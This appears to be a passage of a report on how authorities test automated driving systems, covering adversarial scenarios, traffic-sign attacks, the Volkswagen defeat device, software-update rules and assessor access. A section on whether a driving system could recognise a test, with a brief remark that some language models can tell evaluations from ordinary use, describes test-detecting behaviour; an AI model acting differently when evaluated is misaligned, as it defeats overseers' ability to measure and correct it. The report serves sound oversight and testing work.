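| IL | 25.2% | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| NMP | 24.9% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| PLT | 21.2% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| P3 | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

The crash rates in the table include crashes that also occurred in the original scenes, so the effect of a designed scenario is the increase over the original rate. NMP crashed in 14.5 per cent of the original scenes and 24.2 per cent of the scenarios designed for P3, an increase of 9.7 percentage points. That is about a third of the 27.7-point increase from scenarios designed for NMP. Among NMP, PLT and P3, scenarios designed for a different system produced between an eighth and a half of the increase produced by scenarios designed for the system being tested. Scenarios designed for IL made PLT and P3 crash less often than in the original scenes.

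A good surrogate should therefore be a strong planner. P3 had the fewest crashes in the original scenes, and its scenarios transferred best. A scenario that makes a strong planner fail is more likely to be difficult for all planners, because it is less likely to depend on a mistake that only weaker planners make.

Other measurements vary widely with what the researchers transferred. When *Challenger* kept only the scenes in which one planner failed, a substantial share also caused the other three to fail. This filter selects scenes that are hard in general, so good transfer is less surprising. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a trained program that controls another vehicle remained effective when the researchers replaced the tested planner. On a measure that accounts for responsibility for the failure, it scored 87.8 per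 cent with a similar planner and 86 per cent with one of a different design. The program learned a way of driving rather than one fixed path, which probably helps it remain effective against an unfamiliar planner.

*Off the Rails* (2026) calculated slight changes to camera images that would mislead one planner, then tested them on other planners. Across the 12 combinations, the changes transferred to some extent within one family of planners but hardly at all between different designs. This kind of tampering depends on details of one network that another may not share.

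Seyam and colleagues tested whether training scenes designed for one planner also improve another. They retrained DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, each on scenes designed for itself or for the other, and then tested them in simulated near-collisions. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent with its own scenes, but only to 30.8 per cent with SparseDrive's. Simple scripted scenes, paired with escape paths calculated in the same way, also reduced it to 30.8 per cent, so the scenes found by searching against SparseDrive helped DiffusionDrive no more than scripted ones. SparseDrive benefited more from the other planner's scenes, with its rate falling from 28 to 15.7 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent using its own.

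One reason for poor transfer is that planners have different weaknesses. The search against DiffusionDrive found mostly cut-ins and almost no head-on threats, while the search against SparseDrive found cut-ins, head-on threats and vehicles braking in front.

A crash found on a surrogate may also fail to recur on the car under test because the timing differs. Suppose a search on a surrogate driving at 50 km/h finds a cut-in that causes a crash after five seconds. If the car under test drives at 47 km/h, it will be about 4 metres further back by then, roughly the length of a car, and the other vehicle may pull in with room to spare. The tester can easily correct for this by shifting the timing and trying again. A surrogate is therefore more useful for suggesting where to begin than for supplying a finished test.

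The four planners that *Challenger* tested are research systems evaluated on the same public driving dataset. Manufacturers train on data from their own fleets, so a commercial system may share fewer weaknesses with these research planners than the planners share with each other.

### Published attacks on four commercial cars

The best evidence on whether attacks transfer to secret commercial software comes from tampering with traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered signs could deceive one commercial car's recognition system. Later papers reported high success rates, but almost always on research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three of the published methods on four recent cars from popular brands.

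All three methods place printed patterns on a sign so that the software fails to recognise it. The researchers calculated the patterns using two open models and tested them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car recognised both signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, method and open model. The researchers did three drives for each combination.

The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The methods' overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The original rates also did not predict which method would work. One method that had transferred in 89.8 per cent of its original tests failed against all four cars. Another had transferred in only 18.9 per cent, but one of its patterns worked in all three runs against one car's stop-sign recognition.

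The researchers found a likely reason by experimenting from outside. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Their software apparently stores a sign and its position until the car has passed that position.

This memory makes it much harder to hide a sign. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to recognise the sign as it approaches, and the pattern prevents recognition 90 per cent of the time on each chance. Earlier studies would have reported a success rate of 90 per cent. But the car needs to recognise the sign only once, so the pattern hides it for the whole approach only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Memory also makes it easier to fake a sign. If the software mistakes a pattern for a sign 10 per cent of the time,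 it will do so at least once in ten chances 65 per cent of the time. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some published methods fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker could look inside the model.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, and differences between the recognition models must also have mattered. The one car that did not remember stop signs recognised them in every test, and the only car that the patterns deceived did have a memory. The tests took place in sunshine on an empty car park roof at 5 mph, which gave the cars plenty of time to recognise each sign, so the patterns might work better at normal speeds.

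These results concern printed patterns. A dangerous cut-in may well transfer better because it doesn't depend on the fine detail of an image. But the sign tests also show a problem that affects any surrogate. The researchers had a model of the component that recognises signs in single images. They did not have the surrounding software, which decides what to do with the results and can correct a mistake or make it last longer.

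### What internal signals reveal

Even without gradients, a grey-box tester can learn from how close safe runs came to failure. Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop for a white trailer. In 50 track runs, it first detects the trailer at 60 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 8 metres. All 50 runs end safely, so an outside tester can only rule out failure rates above about 6 per cent. A tester with the detection logs can see that 30 metres is 3.75 standard deviations below the average. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the car will detect the trailer too late about once in 11,000 runs.

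That estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution, since 50 runs contain almost no information about such extreme cases. Glare might occasionally make the software miss the trailer, and the other detection distances would not predict this. Even so, a single detection at 35 metres would give the tester a warning that could not be seen from beside the track, and the tester would know which conditions to try again.

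An error inside the system does not always cause a failure. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 100 simulated runs that had ended safely and added random errors to the output of one module at a time in Pylot, an open modular stack. About 1 per cent of the runs failed when they shifted the predicted positions of other vehicles by up to 10 centimetres, and 17 per cent failed when the shifts were up to half a metre. A tester who counted every error as a danger would greatly overstate the risk, so testers have to read internal signals together with the car's behaviour.

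The same researchers wrote a program that used internal errors to search for scenarios that brought the car close to a collision, with large errors in one chosen module and small errors in the others. It found an average of 216.7 failures attributable to a single module, compared with 79 for the best black-box method. The comparison favours their program, because the black-box methods were not designed to separate the modules. In a preliminary test, one black-box method found 265 failures, of which 57 came from prediction alone, only 6 from perception alone and 190 from several modules or an unclear cause. A search that rewards only closeness to a crash tends to keep finding failures in the weakest module and overlook those in the others.

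Testing modules separately cannot replace testing the whole car, because it can miss faults that spread from one layer to another. *DriveFuzz* (2022) found such faults by testing complete stacks without their source code. A tester can also combine the two approaches, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes, by feeding errors into the connections between modules and observing how the rest of the software handles them. The lorry study by Warner, Eddy and colleagues did this by adding errors to another vehicle's position.

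Internal signals also help to find the cause of a crash. Seyam and colleagues found that DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle before 95.9 per cent of its simulated collisions, and the result changed little when they varied the definition of detection. Someone who saw only the crashes might have asked for better cameras. The researchers call the collisions that followed a detection planning failures, because the planner did not act on the detection, but the system may also have wrongly predicted where the vehicle was heading. The check was possible because DiffusionDrive, although end-to-end, still outputs a list of detected objects.

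After a manufacturer corrects a fault, a tester needs to know whether the correction removed the cause, and repeating the old scenario gives only weak evidence of that. Hanselmann and colleagues took scenarios in which their planner had always crashed and retrained it on ordinary driving, without any dangerous examples. The collision rate in those scenarios fell to 57 per cent. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, so a slightly different driving style was often enough to miss them. On a separate set of busy junctions, the retrained planner crashed slightly more often than before.

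When the researchers added dangerous examples to the training, the rate in the old scenarios fell further, to 29 per cent, and the rate at the junctions fell from 17 to 8 per cent. Only this second improvement shows that the planner had become better at avoiding collisions in general. A tester should therefore search again after every correction, as Dawson and colleagues do by alternating between finding failures and repairing them. The tester can also check the logs. If a corrected car now stops for the white trailer but detects it as late as before, the manufacturer may only have made the car drive more slowly.

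### Different failures, or the same ones sooner?

A black-box tester could run any scenario that a white-box search finds, so with unlimited runs the two would find the same failures. The practical question is whether access to the software reveals failures that an outsider would be very unlikely to find in a realistic number of runs.

The experiments on gradients do not settle whether using them finds different kinds of failures than a black-box search does. Hanselmann and colleagues ran both kinds of search on the same planner, but compared only how many scenarios ended in a crash, not what kinds of crashes they were. Seyam and colleagues found that different planners fail in different ways, which is a good reason to search against the actual planner instead of a surrogate. But a black-box search can also run against the actual planner, and they did not compare their results with one.

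Gradients can even reduce the variety of failures a search finds. Dawson and colleagues point out that a search that always follows the gradient typically ends at a single failure, which may not be the worst. To counteract this, Seyam and colleagues had to divide the possible attacks into a grid of 25 cells, by timing and angle of approach, and search for the best attack in each cell.

*MoDitector*, which used internal signals without gradients, provides the stronger evidence that access to the inside helps find different failures. The white trailer shows why such signals might matter. A search based on distance cannot detect the problem while the car still stops comfortably behind every trailer. But the perception software may be 99 per cent confident that it sees a dark trailer and only 70 per cent confident about a pale one. A tester who can read this confidence knows to try paler trailers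 long before the car's behaviour changes.

Whether the tester also needs gradients depends on how many things can vary. The six camera images in Seyam and colleagues' experiment contain about 24 million colour values, so estimating a gradient by finite differences would take about 24 million runs for each step. Nobody can search at that level of detail without gradients or a surrogate. This matters for tampering, where an attacker can choose the fine detail of a pattern. In ordinary traffic, a lorry's colour, the height of the sun and the path of another vehicle take only a few dozen numbers to describe. For these, a tester who can run the real software thousands of times and read what it detects could probably find most of what a white-box search would. However, no published experiment has yet compared the kinds of failure found with all three kinds of access, using the same planner and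 computing budget.

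## Can a manufacturer pass the test and behave differently on the road?

A test is useful only if the car behaves the same way on the road, and it may not. A manufacturer can write software that detects the test and changes the car's behaviour. It can also tune the car to published test conditions, so that the car does well in those and worse elsewhere. Even a manufacturer acting in good faith can change the software after approval, so that customers drive a version the authority never tested.

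The best-documented case of test detection is Volkswagen's, which involved diesel exhaust rather than driving software. Outsiders tested the cars on the road, read documents and analyzed the code, so the case shows what they can learn from each kind of access.

### Three cars on Californian roads

American regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where its wheels turned on rollers as it followed a published pattern of speeds. The main test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km.

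For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road instead. They rented two diesel cars and obtained a third from a private owner. They drove five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and took one car on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle.

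On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times that amount. In the laboratory, the first emitted about half the limit and the second a little over a third of it. The third car met the limit on the road except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The report did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

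Some ordinary explanations for the gap did not fit. Cold engines usually pollute more, but the laboratory test includes a cold start, whereas the road drives began with warm engines. The equipment and crew made the two cars 150 to 180 kg heavier than in the laboratory, which could hardly account for such a gap. The car on the long trip averaged six times the limit but fell below it when cruising on flat roads, so its emission controls clearly worked some of the time. Thompson and colleagues measured the gap but did not learn its cause. They limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project award at about $69,387.

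### What Volkswagen told the regulators

Manufacturers already had to give regulators a list of every feature that adjusted the emission controls in response to speed, temperature or similar signals. They also had to justify each feature and state what it sensed, according to ICCT (2016), a research organisation that had commissioned the road tests. Volkswagen's list left out the feature that detected when a car was being tested.

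Regulators therefore learned nothing from the requirement, but it simplified the case once they knew the truth. A defeat device is a feature that weakens emission controls in normal driving without a permitted reason. CARB (2015), California's air quality regulator, told Volkswagen that a car with an undisclosed defeat device had no valid certificate.

After the road tests, CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen agreed with the US Department of Justice, its staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered fixes that did not address the cause. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat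 device two weeks later. The scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

The larger 3.0-litre engines show that a manufacturer's assurance can be unreliable. In March 2015, Audi staff told CARB that these engines did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the new models the next day. That autumn, CARB tested two cars with unusual speed patterns that the software did not recognise as a test, and found the same behaviour as in the smaller engines. It did not need the code to do this. Volkswagen denied the finding, but Audi conceded 17 days later that the cars had three undisclosed features, including a defeat device. EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015) reports that the problem extended to every such engine from model years 2009 to 2016.

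### What the code added

In 2017, Contag, Li and colleagues explained the mechanism in *How They Did It*. Without official access, they obtained the engine software from car-tuning enthusiasts and Volkswagen's website for repair shops. Tuners had also circulated technical documents from Bosch, which made the engine controller.

When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within a broad range. It then tracked time and distance and compared them with stored curves for up to seven known tests. Each test had two curves, one for the shortest distance the car should have covered at each moment and one for the longest. If the car's distance fell outside those limits, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the drive. For example, a car that had covered 25 km after 1,877 seconds could not be taking the FTP-75 test. Once the software had ruled out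 every stored test, it switched to its settings for ordinary driving. The engine could then recirculate less exhaust gas, which produces more nitrogen oxides but less soot to wear out the filter.

Mistaking a drive for a test was safer for Volkswagen than mistaking a test for a drive, but when parts began to fail in 2012, engineers suspected that cars were spending too long in test mode on the road. They added a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen later installed the check in customers' cars through a software update that it described as an improvement. Contag and colleagues found the check in four versions of the software dated December 2014, when CARB was already investigating.

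They also wrote a program to look for the same mechanism in other versions of the software. It searched for code that looked up two curves at the same point in time and checked whether the distance driven lay between them. It then compared the curves with published tests. Of 926 versions, 406 contained a potential defeat device. In at least 268 of these, the test detection could affect exhaust recirculation, and the stored settings confirmed that it did in 247 of those.

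The program detects only this design, so Contag and colleagues had to read the Fiat 500X's software by hand to find that it used a timer. The software cleaned one of the car's catalysts less often after the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, when a standard test would normally be ending or over. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars detected tests. A laboratory could have exposed the timer's effect without seeing the code by measuring the car's emissions for an hour.

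In the Volkswagen case, road tests raised suspicion, and the company confessed because regulators could withhold its certificates. Contag and colleagues then used the code to show how the device worked and how widely the company had used it, but they published two years after the confession and knew what to look for. Bosch called the test detection a "customer-specific acoustic condition" in its documents, so an inspector with no reason for suspicion might have overlooked it.

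### Tuning without detection

A large gap between test and road results does not prove that a car detects tests. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 per cent exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. The manufacturers mostly did not hide that their emission controls were weaker on the road, but claimed that legal exemptions allowed this.

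Safety ratings create a similar temptation. Euro NCAP's van Ratingen acknowledged to reporters that manufacturers who are paid to deliver five stars will optimise for them, as Smy reports. The clearest measurement of this comes from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which in 2012 began crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side. In 2016, it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating again. A crash on one side is no harder to survive than the same crash on the other, so the difference must largely reflect which side manufacturers had expected the institute to test.

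The evidence is weaker for crash avoidance. In 2022, the American motoring organisation AAA tested emergency braking in four cars. The institute was then testing it at 12 and 25 mph. The cars avoided a stationary target in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph but in only 6 of 20 at 40 mph. They hit the target every time it crossed their path or they turned in front of it, and the American ratings did not cover either situation. These results are consistent with manufacturers designing for the rated tests, but stopping from a higher speed is also harder for any car.

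Palao and colleagues' four-car study is stronger evidence, because the roadside traffic cones that weakened some cars' braking do not make it physically harder to stop. Testers who want to measure tuning should therefore compare the published test with variations that are no more difficult. For example, if a car stops at 40 and 50 km/h but not at 45, weak brakes cannot explain the failure.

### Could a driving system recognise a test?

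There appears to be no documented case of a driver assistance system or an ADS recognising a test and driving differently because of it. This is only weak reassurance, because Contag and colleagues examined only engine control and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of driving software. Volkswagen's defeat device also went undiscovered for years, even though anyone could buy the cars that contained it.

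An automated driving system could recognise a track test from several clues. The car approaches a soft dummy at an unusually steady speed, against a plain background, at a location that satellite navigation can identify. If engineers wrote a rule that used these clues, an inspector could find it in the code. A trained network could also learn to respond to them without anyone intending it. For example, if its training data contained thousands of runs with foam cars, it might brake more reliably for foam cars than for real ones. Researchers have reported that some language models can distinguish evaluations from ordinary use.

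An outside tester can check for this by running the same scenario in pairs, changing only the clues that a test is under way. Suppose a car avoids 19 of 20 collisions on a well-known track with robots at the controls, but only 12 of 20 on a disused airfield with a human driver. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2 per cent of the time. The tester would still have to rule out other causes, such as a rougher surface, and could not tell from the result whether anyone had intended the difference.

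### When an update needs a new assessment

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update process. Before each update, it must determine whether the new software affects any system that an authority has approved. If so, it must contact the authority before releasing the update.

Under the usual UN procedure, the authority can then record the change without further tests if it considers a harmful effect unlikely. It can also ask for tests and extend the existing approval, or decide that the car needs a new approval.

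A software identification number links a car's software to its approval. UNECE's *UN R156* defines it as an identifier that the manufacturer sets for the software relevant to approval under a particular regulation. A car can have one number for automated lane keeping under Regulation 157 and another for driver assistance under Regulation 171. The manufacturer has to change the number only when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval.

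Assessing a software update by the functions it affects works reasonably well for a conventional program, where an engineer can often show that a change to the parking software doesn't affect emergency braking. But retraining a driving network may alter most of its weights at once. Regulation 156 sets no threshold for how much change requires a new assessment, and the manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether one is needed.

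Repeating the approval tests may not help much either. Suppose the manufacturer retrains a network to detect white trailers sooner, and its failure rate in ordinary cut-ins rises from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. In 1,000 test runs, the expected number of failures rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the authority would probably see none before or after the update. It would be safer for the authority to treat any new weights in the driving network as relevant to the approval, and to require the manufacturer to compare the old and new versions in very many simulated runs.

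The identification number also doesn't prove that the software is unaltered. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to keep a register of the software behind each number, with data for verifying that nobody has altered it. One common method is a checksum, a short code calculated from a file. If the file changes, the code will almost certainly change too. An authority could compare the register with the software in a customer's car and discover an undeclared change, but it would not learn how the change affects the driving. A manufacturer could also declare an update and lie about its purpose, as Volkswagen did with the steering wheel check.

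Regulators are still developing the rules on vehicle software. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to add provisions on software identification and updates to 13 regulations, including those on lane keeping and driver assistance. Manufacturers would have to tell technical services which hardware and software affect a car's performance. They could also apply for separate approval for software in cars already on the road. According to its session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party asked in September 2026 for the revised text to be distributed at its next session, in January 2027.

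Regulation of learned models is at an earlier stage. In October, Japan proposed that the UN group on automated driving identify the problems with end-to-end systems before considering amendments, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Japan said it is hard to see how such systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. A separate proposal, for an "AI Management System", would require manufacturers to control changes to their models and monitor them in use (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). It would regulate the company's processes instead of setting technical requirements, so it would probably not define when a retrained network needs new tests.

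### Which checks would catch which problem?

| Check | Test detection | Tuning to known tests | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | Only if they remove the clue | Yes, within the range tested | Only if repeated after the update |
| Undisclosed scenarios | Only if they remove the clue | Yes | Only if repeated after the update |
| Cars bought anonymously | No, if every car has the software | No | Yes, with new tests |
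| Road tests | Yes, if the difference shows often | Yes, if the difference shows often | Yes, if repeated |
| Comparison of test and fleet data | Yes, with reliable data | Yes, with reliable data | Yes, with reliable data |
| Inspection of code | Yes, if people wrote the detection | Rarely | Shows the change but often not its effect |

Random parameters work well against tuning but less well against detection. One of Volkswagen's stored profiles matched FTP-75 to within 4.2 km. A tester who drove the whole pattern 5 per cent faster would have finished only 0.9 km ahead, probably too little for the software to rule out a test. In a braking test, changing the speed does not disguise a foam car. Euro NCAP's robustness layers go further, because one replaces the robots with a human driver.

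**Undisclosed scenarios** can expose a car that handles only the situations on a published list. They can also keep a car from detecting that it is being tested, as CARB's unusual speed patterns did. CARB had warned manufacturers in September 2015 that it would start additional tests, but the cars were already on the road. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) set out a seven-step method that lets governments and others find suspicious changes in emission controls by testing vehicles, without deciphering the code. A secret scenario loses much of its value once the tester has used it, because the manufacturer can add it to the next round of development.

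**Buying the test car anonymously** protects against specially prepared cars. In 2023, an inquiry found that the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu had set off airbags with a timer instead of the car's crash sensor in some approval tests. Testing a car from a dealer would have prevented that trick. It would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, since one of the cars that passed in CARB's laboratory came from a rental agency. To test the latest software update, the tester needs a car that a customer has had long enough to receive it.

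Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating because a car emits exhaust whenever its engine runs, so a fifteenfold difference shows up within hours. Dangerous driving errors are much rarer. If a car makes one every 50,000 km on average, a 2,000 km drive has only a 4 per cent chance of including one. Road tests are better suited to detecting habits that appear on every trip, such as following too closely or braking late for slower traffic.

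**Comparing test and fleet data** could reveal all three problems even if nobody knew the cause in advance. Suppose a car fails to brake in time in 3 of 300 test cut-ins, while logs from customers' cars show a failure rate of 3 per cent in equally difficult cut-ins. If the true rate in the tests were also 3 per cent, the car would fail three or fewer of the 300 only about 2 per cent of the time. The comparison is fair only if speeds, gaps and weather match. The manufacturer also holds the fleet data and could leave out the worst cases, so an authority would need to check a sample against the original logs.

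**Inspection of code** is the only one of these checks that can show directly that engineers programmed a car to detect tests. It can also uncover test-detecting code that no tester has yet triggered. An end-to-end neural network may contain no such code, and its training data would be more informative than its weights. Thousands of copies of Euro NCAP's published scenarios in that data would suggest that the manufacturer tuned the car to the tests, although it could fairly reply that training on emergency braking makes its cars safer. The authority would then have to test whether the car brakes as well in situations that were not in its training data.

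## What arrangements lie between driving the car and reading the code?

Testers who have the software can inspect its code for a rule that detects tests, and run it thousands of times to find rare failures. Manufacturers have serious reasons for refusing to hand it over, but several arrangements would give testers some of this access while keeping the code secret.

### The case for keeping the software secret

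Companies spend billions of dollars developing driving systems, and much of the result is code, weights and training data that a competitor could copy at almost no cost. A leak would be permanent, because a competitor's engineers could not unlearn what they had read. But every car already carries a compiled copy of its driving software, usually encrypted, and Contag and colleagues obtained Volkswagen's engine software without the company's help. Customers do not have the source code, training data or development tools, and a tester can search for failures without them. Trade secrets are therefore a much better reason to withhold the source code, data and tools than to stop a tester from running the finished software.

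An authority that stored the software of twenty manufacturers would also attract thieves. With a car's weights, an attacker could calculate patterns that hide a stop sign from that car, whereas patterns calculated from open models rarely worked on commercial cars. The authorities' current security is not entirely reassuring. DETA, the UN database they use to exchange approval documents, holds about 153,300 approvals and is due to get two-factor authentication in a new version planned for early 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The simplest solution is for authorities to test the software on a machine that the manufacturer keeps, rather than store it themselves. Keeping the weights secret also only delays an attacker, who can buy a car and try to extract them.

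Authorities lack engineers and computers too. The 2022 text of the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles requires assessors to know the main standards for electronic faults and for hazards that arise without a fault, but its passage on competence does not mention machine learning. A recent UN workshop on replacing physical tests with simulations did not settle what qualifications authorities and technical services would need. But searching for failures takes far less computing than developing a driving system. Seyam and colleagues' search took about 100 processor-hours, which a small laboratory could run. An authority could hire a technical service to run such a search at the manufacturer's expense, though it would still need a few engineers who can judge whether the service searched thoroughly enough.

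Nobody can read a large trained network the way NASA's engineers read Toyota's code, so inspecting the weights will probably reveal little. A tester can still search for failures, because that only requires running the network.

Finally, an authority that inspects a design may come to share responsibility for it. If officials have examined a planner, asked for changes and approved the result, the manufacturer will point to their approval after a crash, and they will be reluctant to conclude that they missed the fault. EU law makes the manufacturer responsible for all aspects of the approval, and lawmakers could add that an inspection doesn't change this. Officials would still be reluctant to find their own mistakes, so a separate body should investigate crashes, as Britain plans. Refusing to inspect would give an authority little protection, since it would also face questions if it approved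 a car without examining it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company writes the software and another builds the car. In October 2026, the British government and its approval authority presented a paper on approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. A software company could then undergo one independent audit instead of a new assessment for each type of car. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the paper also warns that companies might withhold information from each other or from the assessor, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

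### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | What the tester can do | What stays secret | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection at the manufacturer's premises | Read analyses, test results and perhaps code, and question the engineers | Everything, from anyone but the inspector | The manufacturer to show complete files, and the inspector to know what to ask for |
| Witnessed runs | Choose scenarios and watch the manufacturer simulate them | Code, weights and the simulator's workings | The manufacturer to use an accurate simulator and the software in its cars |
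| Sealed copy | Run thousands of unannounced scenarios in the tester's own simulator | Code and weights | The manufacturer to seal the same software that it sells |
| Selected internal signals | See, for example, when the car detected an object and what path it planned | The rest of the stack | The manufacturer to release the signals that the software really used |
| Escrow | Nothing until an agreed event, then examine the code | Code and weights, until that event | The company that stores the copy, and whoever decides that the event has occurred |
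| Cryptographic proof | Verify that a particular model produced a particular result | Code and weights | Whoever checks that the same model is in the cars |

### Inspections and witnessed runs

EU law already lets a manufacturer keep its confidential analyses in its own offices if the authority can inspect them there. The manufacturer must keep them available for ten years after production ends, according to the legal text that Ciuffo and colleagues reproduce.

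Britain has tried a similar arrangement for source code in telecoms. Since 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre funded by the Chinese company Huawei have examined the code for the company's network equipment. In 2018, the centre's oversight board reported that it could not be sure British networks were running the code the centre had examined, because the centre could not reliably rebuild the finished programs from that code. A car inspector could run into the same problem. The remedy is to watch the manufacturer build the software and compare the result with the software in a customer's car.

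The EU's rules on simulation, published on EUR-Lex, already contain provisions useful for witnessed runs. The manufacturer must store every version of the simulation software that produced evidence for the approval, be able to trace the data to the version, and be able to repeat exactly any simulation with random elements. An assessor could therefore pick a cut-in from the files and ask the manufacturer to run it again. If the smallest distance between the vehicles was 1.84 metres in the files, it should be the same in the new run. The assessor could then shorten the gap by a metre, or make the trailer white, and get a result that the manufacturer had no chance to select.

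Euro NCAP comes close to this when it draws test cases at random and has the manufacturer upload the simulations, although nobody watches the runs. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission has proposed allowing simulated confirmatory tests under the new UN rules. Under the proposal, these tests could cover situations inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD, within the limits of the simulator. An assessor without the driving software would have to ask the manufacturer to run the tests.

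### Checking secret results with a few physical tests

Balcombe (2020) pointed out in *Certification of AVs* that it isn't feasible to write a track test into the rules for every combination of system and operational design domain. Balcombe expected manufacturers to submit simulation results from tools they chose themselves. An assessor then has to judge results it can't reproduce.

A procedure for this situation comes from de Gelder and Op den Camp (2020), in *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios*. They designed it for permission to test vehicles on public roads, but suggest that it could be a starting point for type approval. An applicant provides the vehicle, an independent assessor evaluates it, and an authority sets the requirements and makes the decision. They assume that the applicant will not disclose detailed results and that the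 assessor can't afford to repeat every test. The work has four steps:

1. The applicant lists the tests that the vehicle's ODD and driving task call for. The assessor compares the list with its own outline of what such tests should cover, and the process starts again if something important is missing.
2. The applicant runs nearly all the tests, mostly in simulation, and reports only a rating for each: fail, acceptable, fair or good.
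3. The assessor carries out some of the tests physically. It chooses those without a result, those with a suspicious result, and others as spot checks.
4. The assessor compares the results and advises the authority. If the vehicle failed only in poor light, for example, the assessor could recommend allowing it to drive only between sunrise and sunset.

The ratings depend on comparing a measurement with three thresholds. For a cut-in, the measurement might be the smallest distance between the two cars, with thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 metres. A rating of "good" would then mean that the vehicle stayed more than 2 metres from the other car, but it would not show when the vehicle detected that car or how it planned its response.

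A few physical tests can check many such ratings because the applicant doesn't know which ones the assessor will choose. If the assessor draws 30 of 1,000 ratings at random and track tests confirm all 30, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about a tenth of the 1,000 are wrong.

In de Gelder and Op den Camp's invented example, the assessor repeats six of 14 tests. The vehicle does at least as well as the applicant reported in three of them and worse in the other three, including one fail that the applicant had reported as a pass. The applicant also reported failing a test that the assessor did not repeat.

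Seven of the unrepeated tests in this example have passing ratings. If the six physical tests were a random sample, about half of those seven ratings are probably too high as well. The procedure is weak here because it accepts all seven as reported unless the assessor has reason to doubt a test and chooses to repeat it. Euro NCAP is stricter, because a failed check reduces the score for the whole range, including cells nobody tested.

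The penalties are also mild. Exaggerated ratings and merely acceptable results both count as "non-conformities". In the suggested scheme, the assessor deducts one to three points out of 100 for each, and a vehicle that loses all its points fails. If all 30 of an assessor's spot checks found an exaggeration, the assessor would deduct at most 90 points for them. De Gelder and Op den Camp offer these numbers only as an illustration, and the assessor can advise against approval before the vehicle loses all its points. But a real scheme should treat repeated exaggeration as a reason to distrust all the applicant's results.

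Rare failures are a harder problem, because a single physical run will almost certainly go well and appear to confirm a rating of "good". The spot checks can show that the simulator is accurate in typical runs, but not that it reproduces the exceptional ones. They also can't cover tests that are too dangerous for a track, or hazards neither side thought of, such as a white trailer. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open how to prove that simulations and a few physical tests add up to a reliable evaluation.

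After approval, they would require the applicant to upload detailed driving data so that the authority can monitor the vehicle. This data could reveal more about the system than the test results that the procedure keeps secret. If an authority can protect the driving data, it could probably protect detailed test results too.

### A sealed copy in the assessor's simulator

De Gelder and Op den Camp rule out simulation by the assessor because they expect that no applicant will provide a model of its vehicle. A manufacturer might agree to provide a sealed model, which the assessor could run but not easily read. At each step, the assessor's simulator would send the model camera images, the model would return steering and braking commands, and the simulator would move the car and produce the next images.

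Engineers already have a standard container for exchanging simulation models, the Functional Mockup Unit, which OpenMSL's *List of Abbreviations* defines. It can hold a compiled program without the source code. Compiled programs can still be read, with difficulty, so the manufacturer might also want encryption, or a locked computer that its staff bring and take away afterwards.

With a sealed copy, an assessor could run as many tests as it needed. Subset simulation takes about 4,000 runs to measure a failure rate of one in 10,000. At ten seconds each, these runs would take 11 hours on one computer running in real time, compared with 333 hours on a track at five minutes each. The assessor could also keep its scenarios secret, so the manufacturer couldn't tune the car to them.

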